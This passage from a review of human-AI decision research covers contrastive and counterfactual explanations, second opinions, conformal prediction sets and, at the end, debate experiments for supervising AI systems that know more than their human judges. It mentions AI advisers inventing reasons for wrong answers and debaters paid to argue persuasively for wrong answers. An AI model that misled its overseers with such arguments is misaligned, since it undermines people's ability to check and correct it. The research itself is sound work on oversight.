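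A single answer can also mislead people less than ChatGPT's did in 2023. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict. People who read them did not accept more wrong advice than people who got no explanation. The researchers suggest that such explanations make flawed reasoning easier to spot, but warn that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive. If single-answer explanations improve in this way, an opposing argument has less overreliance to correct, and its break-even accuracy falls.

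People's own skill also matters. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of people, who now had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. A complete output with a verdict and a confidence score now made people less accurate than having no help.

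## Which alternative is shown, and what people learn from it

When a claim is either true or false, an AI has only one alternative to show, and that alternative is right whenever the AI's answer is wrong. Many questions have more possible answers. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose from seven exercises, so an AI that recommended pilates for Natalie had six alternatives it could show. Which one it shows can affect what people learn and, when the AI is wrong, whether they see the right answer.

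### Finding the foil a person has in mind

People rarely state the foil when they ask why, so whoever answers has to guess it. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied "because that's where the money is", as if the question were why he didn't rob other places.

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how listeners work out the foil. They had 200 people in the United States read 15 short scenes. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. Some participants chose the foil they thought someone had in mind when asking "Why did Sally open the window?", such as turning on the air conditioning. Other groups chose what could happen next, what was most similar to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with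 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected to happen next.

Language models could only partly infer the same foils. Their most frequent choice matched people's in 10 of the 15 scenes for GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, and in 12 for Llama-3.1-70B. Guessing among the three options would match in about five. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

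A wrong guess matters because the foil determines what the explanation leaves out. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get free coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has coffee in her office is out. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of another colleague's, the explanation includes only two of those parts, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

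Winikoff then asked people about explanations of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. The 104 people in the analysis preferred the contrastive explanation in two of six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it, and left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that people hadn't expected the robot to toss it, so they weren't wondering why it used a spatula instead. People who read contrastive explanations still trusted both systems more, but the experiment didn't test whether they could catch a mistake.

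### How the system predicts a foil

Many existing methods use the AI's closest alternative as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues object that this alternative reflects how the model reasons and may not be what a person would have chosen. Asking people to decide first would solve this, but they tend to dislike it, so the researchers' system predicts what a typical layperson would choose.

Buçinca and colleagues' method begins with a task model, which finds the recommended answer. The model describes each person and each exercise by intensity, three goals (heart and lung fitness, muscle, and flexibility), whether the exercise takes place indoors, and whether it takes place in a group. It scores how well the exercise matches the person on each dimension, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The researchers learned the weights from an exercise expert's comparisons of pairs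 of exercises. In tests on characters not used to learn the weights, the model's choice matched the expert's on 86% of pairs.

A second model uses the same formula with different weights, which the researchers learned from 100 choices by 20 laypeople. The foil is the exercise this model scores highest, other than the recommended one. The system then compares the two exercises on each dimension, using the expert's weights. These made-up figures show how the system could choose resistance training as Natalie's foil.

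| What Natalie needs | Match with pilates | Match with resistance training | Expert's weight | Laypeople's weight | Pilates' advantage with the expert's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| More muscle | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| More flexibility | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Indoor exercise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group exercise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the expert's weights, pilates scores 8 and resistance training 7, so the system recommends pilates. The laypeople in this example care more about muscle and less about flexibility. With their weights, resistance training scores 8 and pilates 7.5, so resistance training becomes the foil. The two exercises differ only in muscle and flexibility, so the explanation covers only these.

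Finally, the language model GPT-4 turns the comparison into prose. It is instructed to acknowledge the foil's advantages first and then explain where the recommended exercise is better. But it receives only the names of the dimensions, not the sizes of the differences, so its text can't explain why flexibility should count for more than muscle.

The lay model, which predicts what people would choose, correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer only 69% of the time, partly because people's choices varied a lot. In a separate check, its foil matched the task model's second choice in 63% of cases, so the two ways of choosing a foil often lead to the same explanation.

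### What people learned

To test the system, Buçinca and colleagues had 628 adults in the United States choose exercises for fictional characters. Each person chose for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, and then for five more without help. A simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14 (71.4%).

One group had no AI, and another read single-answer explanations. Three groups read contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's answer with a different alternative for each group: the choice a layperson was predicted to make, a random exercise, or the person's own first answer. The later accuracy figures account for how well people did at the start.

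| What people saw | Later unaided accuracy | Overreliance during assistance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Single-answer explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive explanation, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive explanation, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive explanation, own first answer as foil | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen predicted foils did significantly better afterwards than people who had read single-answer explanations. The 8-point difference is less than half a question out of five. People who had read single-answer explanations did not do significantly better than people who had no AI, which Gajos and Mamykina had also found.

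While the AI was helping, people's accuracy was 56% with predicted foils and 58% with single-answer explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. People without an AI got only 31% right, but both groups with an AI would have got 71% right by accepting every recommendation.

The contrastive explanations were more focused than the single-answer ones, so people might have learned more because they had less to read. The explanations with random foils help to test this, because they had the same format as those with predicted foils. People who read the random-foil explanations got 41% right afterwards, only slightly more than the single-answer group. This suggests that a comparison teaches more when it addresses a mistake people are likely to make. However, the 6-point difference between predicted and random foils could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random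 exercise usually met some of a character's needs. In medicine, a random treatment might be so unsuitable that comparing it with the right one would teach a doctor nothing.

The group whose own first answers were used as foils did not learn significantly more than the single-answer group, or significantly less than the group with predicted foils, although their foils should have been ideal because they matched exactly what each person thought. When people's first answers agreed with the AI's, they got a single-answer explanation, so they saw fewer comparisons. Their first answers did improve during the experiment, while those of people without an AI showed no overall improvement.

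The group without an AI matters because people can improve through practice alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines upskilling as making better decisions after assistance ends than one would have made without ever receiving it. By this definition, the predicted foils raised skill by 15 percentage points, and the gain lasted at least a few minutes.

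Other kinds of AI help may have the opposite effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. The people who asked may already have been weaker at puzzles, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

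The benefit of foils is less certain in open conversation. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, most of them students, each used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One chatbot presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, and offered questions about them. Its users understood the puzzle better than users of a standard chatbot, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers could not rule out chance. A chatbot that gave hints before solutions did clearly better than the standard one.

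The contrastive chatbot offered about 2.5 quizzes per task, but people answered only about 0.8 of them, so many may have skipped the part that required thought. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and had no summaries or quizzes, so it is hard to say what caused any difference in learning. Users of the standard chatbot badly overestimated their understanding of the academic concept, rating it 4.65 out of 5 but scoring only 1.9 out of 3 when a researcher graded it.

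What people learn from an explanation also depends on whether the explanation is true. In the exercise experiment, the AI supported even its wrong recommendations with true facts. Buçinca and colleagues warn that a design that teaches well could spread misinformation if its facts were false. A language model that invents a reason to prefer a wrong answer could leave people worse at deciding after they stop using it.

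### Autonomy and open-mindedness

People who saw a foil before deciding felt freer to make their own choice than people who read single-answer explanations, and about as free as people with no AI. Both random and predicted foils had this effect, so it probably came from seeing two options rather than from the quality of the comparison.

People who gave their own answer first felt less free. They also felt less competent than people in the other AI groups, and less connected to the AI. Buçinca and colleagues had expected that an AI critiquing each decision might seem like a micromanager.

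Among people who had help from an AI, those who felt more autonomous relied less on its wrong answers but were also less accurate overall, though both correlations were weak (−0.15). How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so designers can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether explanations teach anything.

Some people learned more than others from the predicted foils. Buçinca and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and take other opinions seriously. Among people who saw predicted foils, high scorers got 52% right afterwards and low scorers got 42%. With single-answer explanations, the figures were 40% and 38%. Less open-minded people gained little from the comparison, though they may most need help considering another answer. How much people enjoyed mental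 effort made no significant difference.

### A foil that teaches and a foil that rescues

Overreliance was 58% both with predicted foils and with single-answer explanations. If seeing two options made people think more carefully, they should have accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes with foils. When the AI was wrong, people with an AI chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without one.

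The way the researchers created the mistakes may explain this. When the simulated AI was meant to be wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that the lay model predicted people were most likely to choose. The foil was the next most likely wrong choice. Both exercises on the screen were therefore wrong, and the explanation gave correct reasons why the recommended one was the better of the two. Studying the comparison closely gave people no more reason to choose one of the other five. The AI's mistakes were also ones that people were likely to make themselves, which probably made them harder to notice.

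The experiment therefore tested foils that teach, which are tempting wrong answers. They are useful when the AI is right and can show what is wrong with them. A foil can save someone from a wrong recommendation only if the foil is the right answer. The best candidate for this is the answer most likely to be right if the recommendation is wrong, which will often be the AI's second choice. One exercise can serve both purposes, but a designer should look at what people get wrong to correct misconceptions, and at what the AI might have missed to catch its mistakes.

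Switching to the foil corrects an AI's mistake only when the foil is the right answer. The share of the AI's mistakes for which the foil is right is therefore the most that switching can add to accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. This share is 100% for true-or-false claims, which helps explain why the two-sided explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment could reduce overreliance so much. It was zero for the predicted foils in the exercise experiment.

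Most systems would fall between these extremes. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its foil is the right answer for half of its 20 mistakes. Switching to the foil could correct at most ten decisions. If people switch in four of those ten cases, but also in four of the 80 where the AI was right, they gain nothing overall.

When people in the exercise experiment rejected the AI's recommendation, those who had been shown the foil chose it more often than those who had read single-answer explanations and not seen it. They chose random foils about as often as predicted ones, so simply seeing an option seems to have made people more likely to pick it. Showing a correct foil might therefore have improved some decisions.

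Results from the people who answered first give a reason for doubt. If they did about as well on their own as the group without an AI, their first answer, which became the foil, was right on more than a quarter of the questions the AI got wrong. Yet overreliance in this group was still 59%, although deciding first had reduced it in the 2021 experiment that Buçinca led. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were unusually persuasive because each one directly opposed the person's own choice. The 59% also includes questions that people had first answered wrongly, so it doesn't show how often people gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

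A contrastive explanation always gives reasons against the foil, even when the foil is right. Giving people reasons against the AI's recommendation may work better. In *Adjust for Trust*, doing this when people's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved their accuracy by 8–20%. Giving such reasons every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

### Changing the input instead of the answer

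A counterfactual explanation also brings another answer to mind, but it describes how the input would have to change to produce that answer rather than arguing against it. Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested such explanations with seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years of experience, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation.

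Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged whether each survivor reached the target position and whether the survivor compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning back. They then saw the AI's score with an explanation and could change their answers. One version of the explanation showed a chart of the three measurements that most influenced the AI's score. The other added a counterfactual in words, such as how much smaller certain shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for the AI's score to change from full to limited movement.

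Each person judged eight cases with each version, and the AI was right on only three of the eight. The first three rows below show how the number of decisions changed when people also saw counterfactuals. The last two show how far people's F1 scores fell below those of their own first judgments when the AI was wrong. The F1 score runs here from 0 to 100 and counts both missed cases and false alarms against people.

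| Result | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores rejected | 11 more, out of 35 | 28 more, out of 50 |
| Right AI scores rejected | 6 more, out of 21 | 4 more, out of 30 |
| Right decisions overall | 5 more, out of 56 | 24 more, out of 80 |
| Fall in F1 score with the chart only | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Fall in F1 score with counterfactuals | 2.8 | 14.0 |

Judging by the decisions alone, laypeople gained much more from counterfactuals than therapists did, and lost less. On balance, counterfactuals would help laypeople if the AI were less than about 81% accurate, and therapists if it were less than about 52% accurate.

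The F1 scores suggest a much smaller benefit. When the AI was wrong, counterfactuals reduced the harm to laypeople's performance by only 4 points, and laypeople still performed much worse than in their own first judgments. The mismatch probably arises because the decision counts compare only final answers. If people judged more cases correctly on their own before seeing the counterfactuals, some of the benefit in the counts would not come from the explanations. With so few participants, the break-even figures are at best a rough guide.

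Counterfactuals also lowered people's trust in the AI from about 74 to 45 out of 100. Lee and Chew see this as better calibration, because 45 is closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 37.5%. But with an AI this inaccurate, anything that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same fall would have made their trust less accurate. The counterfactuals also added 21 seconds to each decision for therapists and 17 for laypeople.

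Counterfactuals don't always make people more cautious. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared them with no explanation. Counterfactuals that gave a range of input values made people rely on the AI more, but only when people could see all the relevant information about the case. Those that gave a single value had no significant effect. Lee and Chew's participants already had a chart that may have encouraged them to trust the AI, leaving more unwarranted trust for the counterfactuals to reduce.

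## Second opinions, dissenting models and several answers to one question

When two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, so people could use disagreement as a sign to doubt an AI. This works only if the answers disagree more often when the AI is wrong, and if people respond by catching its mistakes instead of distrusting all its advice. Researchers have tested the idea with an AI's second choice, other people's opinions, a second model, and several answers from one language model.

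### Explaining the AI's second choice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues showed participants the AI's verdict, whereas Si and colleagues hid it from people who read arguments for both answers. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 four-option questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions, about as often as people working alone. Each group had around 100 people.

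Every group with an AI saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw reasons for the answer, and a third saw reasons for the AI's top two answers. For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted words. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote the reasons with help from a test preparation book.

Seeing reasons for two answers did not make people significantly more or less accurate than seeing reasons for one. Neither improved accuracy significantly over seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right without help, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the answer.

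On the beer reviews and law school questions, reasons for the top answer alone tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Giving reasons for both answers weakened both effects. On the book reviews, however, reasons for the top answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and people learned to ignore it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second choice only when the AI's confidence was below its median, where it made most of its mistakes. In each set of reviews, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 low-confidence reviews and one of the other 25. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, even when a researcher picked the highlighted text by hand.

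Bansal and colleagues point out that people can suspect an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. The AI was also right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews (72%). That is above the 60% at which two-sided explanations broke even in Si and colleagues' experiment, so the second choice may have appeared too often. A lower confidence threshold might work better.

### Opinions from another adviser

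A second opinion from another person or model might catch mistakes that the AI can't catch itself. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had 428 crowdworkers judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The crowdworkers saw an AI's answer for each review, and the AI was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw the answer of another crowdworker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

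These other workers agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on the group. In all three groups, second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the group with the most agreement, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. The break-even accuracy is therefore about 66%, which is close to the figures for paired arguments and below the AI's actual accuracy of 75%.

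People reacted to disagreement about the same way whether or not the AI was right. When a worker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, the odds that a person followed the AI fell by about 70% if the AI was right and 68% if it was wrong. Agreement did not make people follow the AI more often.

How people should have reacted depends on how good the other workers were. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of workers agreed with the AI's right and wrong answers, and the figures below follow from those rates.

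| Workers giving the second opinion | How often they were right | AI right when they agreed | AI right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI most | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Agreed about half the time | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Agreed least | 42% | 78% | 74% |

When the first set of workers disagreed with the AI, it was right less often than usual, although still more often than they were. The AI was right about as often as usual when the other two sets disagreed with it, but people still relied on it much less. A second opinion can therefore do harm if readers can't tell how good it is.

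In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the same opinions either as another worker's or as another AI's. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer.

A third experiment let people decide when to ask for a second opinion. Only 75 of the roughly 200 people who could ask did so. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, though this could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 who consulted the workers who agreed with the AI more often with similar people who couldn't ask. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among the others, and underreliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73% among those who asked and 69% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When people consulted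 the workers who agreed with the AI least, underreliance did rise.

This is the most promising result of the three experiments, but it comes from an unplanned comparison and a small group who chose to ask for a second opinion. Most people didn't ask for one, so a button offering it would not help them.

### A model that disagrees and explains why

The second opinions in those experiments came without reasons, so people had little to help them decide when the advisers disagreed. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) added reasons in *Dissenting Explanations*, where participants tried to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones that crowdworkers had written after seeing only a hotel's name and website.

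A dissenting explanation gives the reasons behind another model's different answer. To generate these explanations, the researchers trained two different kinds of model on the same reviews, with accuracies of 87% and 79%. The models disagreed on about 10% of the reviews set aside for testing. For each of these, a standard tool called LIME estimated which words had most influenced each model, by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour on similar text. People saw the first model's answer with the words that supported it highlighted. Below it, they read that another model disagreed and saw the words that supported that model's answer.

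In the experiment, 178 participants in four groups judged the same 20 reviews, eight of which the first model got wrong. People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong answers than people who saw only that model's explanation, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The people who saw the dissenting explanation also accepted fewer wrong answers than a group who saw the first model's own highlighting of words for and against its answer. This suggests that the other model's contrary verdict mattered more than the extra highlighting.

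A further comparison in the full version of the paper, *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), makes the result less encouraging. Another 45 people judged the reviews without any AI and got 61% right. They never saw the first model's answers, yet they agreed with it about as often as people who saw dissenting explanations. The two groups' judgments differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. So the dissent seems to have cancelled the AI's influence without helping people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This did no harm because the model was right on only 60% of these reviews, no more often than people working alone. If dissent cancelled the influence of a model that was right 87% of the time, people would get about 26 fewer answers right in every 100 than if they had followed the model.

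That loss is less likely if dissent appears only when two good models really disagree, because they tend to disagree on hard questions. Reingold and colleagues ran computer tests on 320 reviews with a first model that was right 88% of the time. In one test, an ordinary second model disagreed with it on about 28 reviews. The first model was right on only about 45% of those, so readers would have had good reason to doubt it.

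Dissent is less informative when designers train a model to produce it. When the researchers trained the second model to contradict the first as well as to answer correctly, the number of disagreements nearly doubled, to about 53. But the second model corrected no more of the first one's mistakes than before, and the first model was now right on about 74% of the disputed reviews. For roughly 80% of reviews, the researchers could also get a model to give the opposite answer by retraining it on that single review. This kind of dissent can be produced for most correct answers too, so its presence alone gives readers almost no help in deciding whether to doubt the AI.

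### Two passages or three

A language model may also answer the same question differently when someone asks it again. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After guessing, people read one, two or three passages that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. People then answered three comprehension questions, one about the main answer and two about supporting details.

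Compared with people who read consistent passages, those who read contradictory ones thought the AI was less capable but scored about the same on comprehension. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, contradictions improved comprehension. The improvement was significant for people who read two passages, but not three.

The researchers then used their data to simulate AIs that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Over this range, two passages led to better comprehension than one, and three generally led to worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a manageable contradiction makes people read more carefully. With three passages, people could choose the answer that appeared most often. One participant was confident in the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

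Understanding the material doesn't necessarily lead to an accurate decision, though, because two of the three comprehension questions were about details, which a person can understand without knowing whether the main answer is true. Everyone also faced the same main question, so the best number of passages might differ for other questions.

The experiment gives some evidence about decisions, because the researchers recorded who switched from their first guess to the AI's answer. When three passages disagreed, the researchers counted the majority answer as the AI's.

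| What people read | Wrong guess, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Right guess, AI wrong: switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two passages that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three passages that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

With film reviews, Lu and colleagues found that people were about 20 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they saw a dissenting passage than when they saw three passages that agreed. This was true whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, so the disagreement didn't help people tell good answers from bad ones, though the numbers are small.

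### Lists that grow with the AI's uncertainty

An AI can give a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, that gets longer when the AI is less certain. The designer chooses how often the list should contain the right answer, then uses a method called conformal prediction to determine which answers to include.

Suppose a designer wants the right exercise to be on the list 80% of the time, and tests the AI on nine people whose right exercise is already known. The AI gave those exercises probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. If the next person is similar to these nine, the probability the AI gives their right exercise is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps above, between and below these figures. Eight of the ten gaps are above 30%, so there is an 80% chance that the right exercise gets at least 30%. The list should therefore include every exercise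 with a probability of 30% or more.

If the AI gives pilates 45%, resistance training 35% and everything else less than 10%, Natalie sees two exercises. If it gives running 85% for someone else, that person sees only running. The lists include the right answer for 80% of people overall, but they may miss it more often in difficult cases.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists with 450 people on three tasks. People identified the object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's top three answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The screen also gave the chance that the list contained the right answer, for example 92%, but did not show which answer the AI ranked first.

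| Task | AI's first choice right | Right answer in the top three | Right answer in the prediction set | Average length of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 |
| Emotions | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Names | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 |

When the AI's first choice was wrong, the prediction set still contained the right answer roughly 65% to 80% of the time, whereas the predicted foils in the exercise experiment were never correct.

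On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of three answers or no help. For emotions, they got 59% right with prediction sets and 55% with lists of three. The lists of three contained the right answer at least as often as the prediction sets, so the advantage came from the prediction sets being shorter and from their length showing how uncertain the AI was. When the researchers made the prediction sets for emotions slightly longer, accuracy fell to 57%. Neither kind of list consistently made people faster or slower.

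The trial is good evidence against always showing three answers, but weaker evidence for showing alternatives. Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer, and a set with one answer is just an ordinary recommendation. No group saw only the AI's first choice, so the trial can't show whether longer lists helped people more than that choice alone would have. For emotions and names, the AI's first choice was right more often than people were with any kind of help. People with lists outperformed the AI only on the object task.

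A larger study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), tested whether people should be free to reject the whole list. It collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI alone was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. Some people had to choose from the list, called a prediction set, while others could also select "Other" and pick any category.

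People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could choose outside it, at every reasonable setting for how often the list should contain the right answer. Having to choose from the list guarantees a mistake when the right answer is missing, but on average, people who could choose outside it didn't recognize those cases well enough to do better overall. When the list included the right answer, people also did better with shorter lists, except on easy photographs.

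The restriction can harm some people even when it raises average accuracy. Someone who would have recognised the object without help must get it wrong if the AI has left the right answer off the list. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a way for designers to limit how often this happens. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between preventing such harm and raising average accuracy.

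Lists also leave out information that a non-expert could use. With the 30% cutoff, Natalie would see the same two exercises whether the AI gave pilates 65% and resistance training 31%, or 36% and 34%. In the first case, she should probably choose pilates unless she has information the AI lacks. In the second, the AI scores them almost equally. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't settle how a person should use a prediction set. An expert may be able to choose between the remaining answers, but a non-expert who sees no ranking may have to guess.

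### When two answers share a mistake

Agreement between two advisers is reassuring only if they tend to be wrong on different questions. Suppose each answers 80% of true-or-false questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). But if the second adviser always repeats the first one's answer, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, which is no better than the first adviser alone.

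More generally, if one adviser is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they are right when they agree on such a question is

*ab* ÷ [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

The next table compares this ideal with what the agreement rates in two of the studies imply.

| Advisers | First adviser right overall | Right when both agree, if mistakes were unrelated | Right when both agree, in fact |
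|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review AI and the workers who agreed with it most | 75% | 88% | 80% |
| Two hotel-review models | 88% | 98% | 91–92% |

Lu and colleagues chose those workers because they agreed with the AI, so the workers probably shared more of its mistakes than typical workers would. Reingold and colleagues didn't select their ordinary second models for agreement, but they trained them on the same reviews as the first model. Depending on the training method, the second models corrected only 28% to 40% of the first model's mistakes and gave the same wrong answer on the rest. An assistant that warned people only when the two models disagreed would have missed most of the first model's errors.

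People seem to make little allowance for whether two answers are independent. In the Nobel experiment, all seven people who had guessed correctly and then read two passages naming Germany gave up the right answer, even though the second passage only reworded the first and so added no evidence that it was correct. However, all three people who had guessed correctly and then read a single wrong passage also gave up the right answer, so the repetition may not have made things worse.

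A model that answers the same question twice often repeats itself. Before their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to 20 questions that invite misconceptions. Most often, the two answers differed only in wording. A reader who asks again to check an answer may therefore get the same mistake in different words.

Designers can try to make two models' mistakes overlap less. Reingold and colleagues did this by giving the first model's mistakes extra weight when they trained the second. The share of mistakes that the second model corrected rose from 28% to 40%, while its own accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. This added about 20 disagreements across the 320 reviews, but only four or five corrected a mistake. In the rest, the first model was right, so the dissent would have given readers a reason to doubt a correct answer.

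## Two AI advisers arguing before a human judge

Paired arguments and second opinions leave the reader to find the flaws alone, because neither side answers the other. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and reply to each other, and a person who knows less than either system picks the winner. This should favour the truth as long as refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The researchers designed debate for training and supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them, not for everyday advice.

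Suppose one adviser recommends resistance training to Natalie because it builds the most muscle. She may not notice that the argument leaves out flexibility, but an adviser arguing for Pilates would point it out. If the first adviser has no good reply, Natalie learns of a weakness she might have missed if each adviser had only made their own case.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign. That answer is right only about half the time, so a consultant is a much worse adviser than most AI assistants. The earliest experiments on people instead compared judging with arguments to judging without them.

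### Written arguments about a story people could see

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Fourteen hired writers read the stories and argued either for the right answer to a question or for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

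The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, which was not enough to read it through. Sometimes they had only the story, sometimes also the extracts, and sometimes the arguments as well. They did best with the extracts and no arguments. About half of the questions had wrong answers that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On those questions, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the extracts, and 72% with both the extracts and the arguments. Nearly a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments. Judges who reported reading the arguments did no better than those who ignored them.

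The writers hadn't responded to each other, so a misleading argument went unanswered. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to add a counterargument to each of the original arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a trial group. They had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. The pay scheme rewarded abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure in one round and 75% sure in a later one.

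| What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and extracts, 60% rule | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Arguments and counterarguments as well, 60% rule | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and extracts, 75% rule | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Arguments and counterarguments as well, 75% rule | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the 60% rule, judges who read arguments were also more often confident and wrong.

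This is the most direct human test of rebuttal, and rebuttal didn't help. But the exchange ended with the counterargument, and judges couldn't ask about anything still unclear. They could also search the story themselves and needed to find the right passage, so the extracts may already have given them most of what the arguments could offer. Debate might matter more to someone who can't read the source at all.

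### Hidden stories and verified quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the advisers could read the story. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and whatever the advisers chose to quote. Software highlighted any passage an adviser had copied word for word, so judges knew that highlighted quotations were real. An adviser could still leave out the sentence that mattered or misdescribe what a quotation meant.

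Most of the advisers were people, standing in for future AI systems that argue better than those of 2023. The 19 participants took turns as advisers and judges. Twelve were students on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. After each round, the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so both formats had the same total space. Other sessions used GPT-4 as the adviser.

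| Advisers | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
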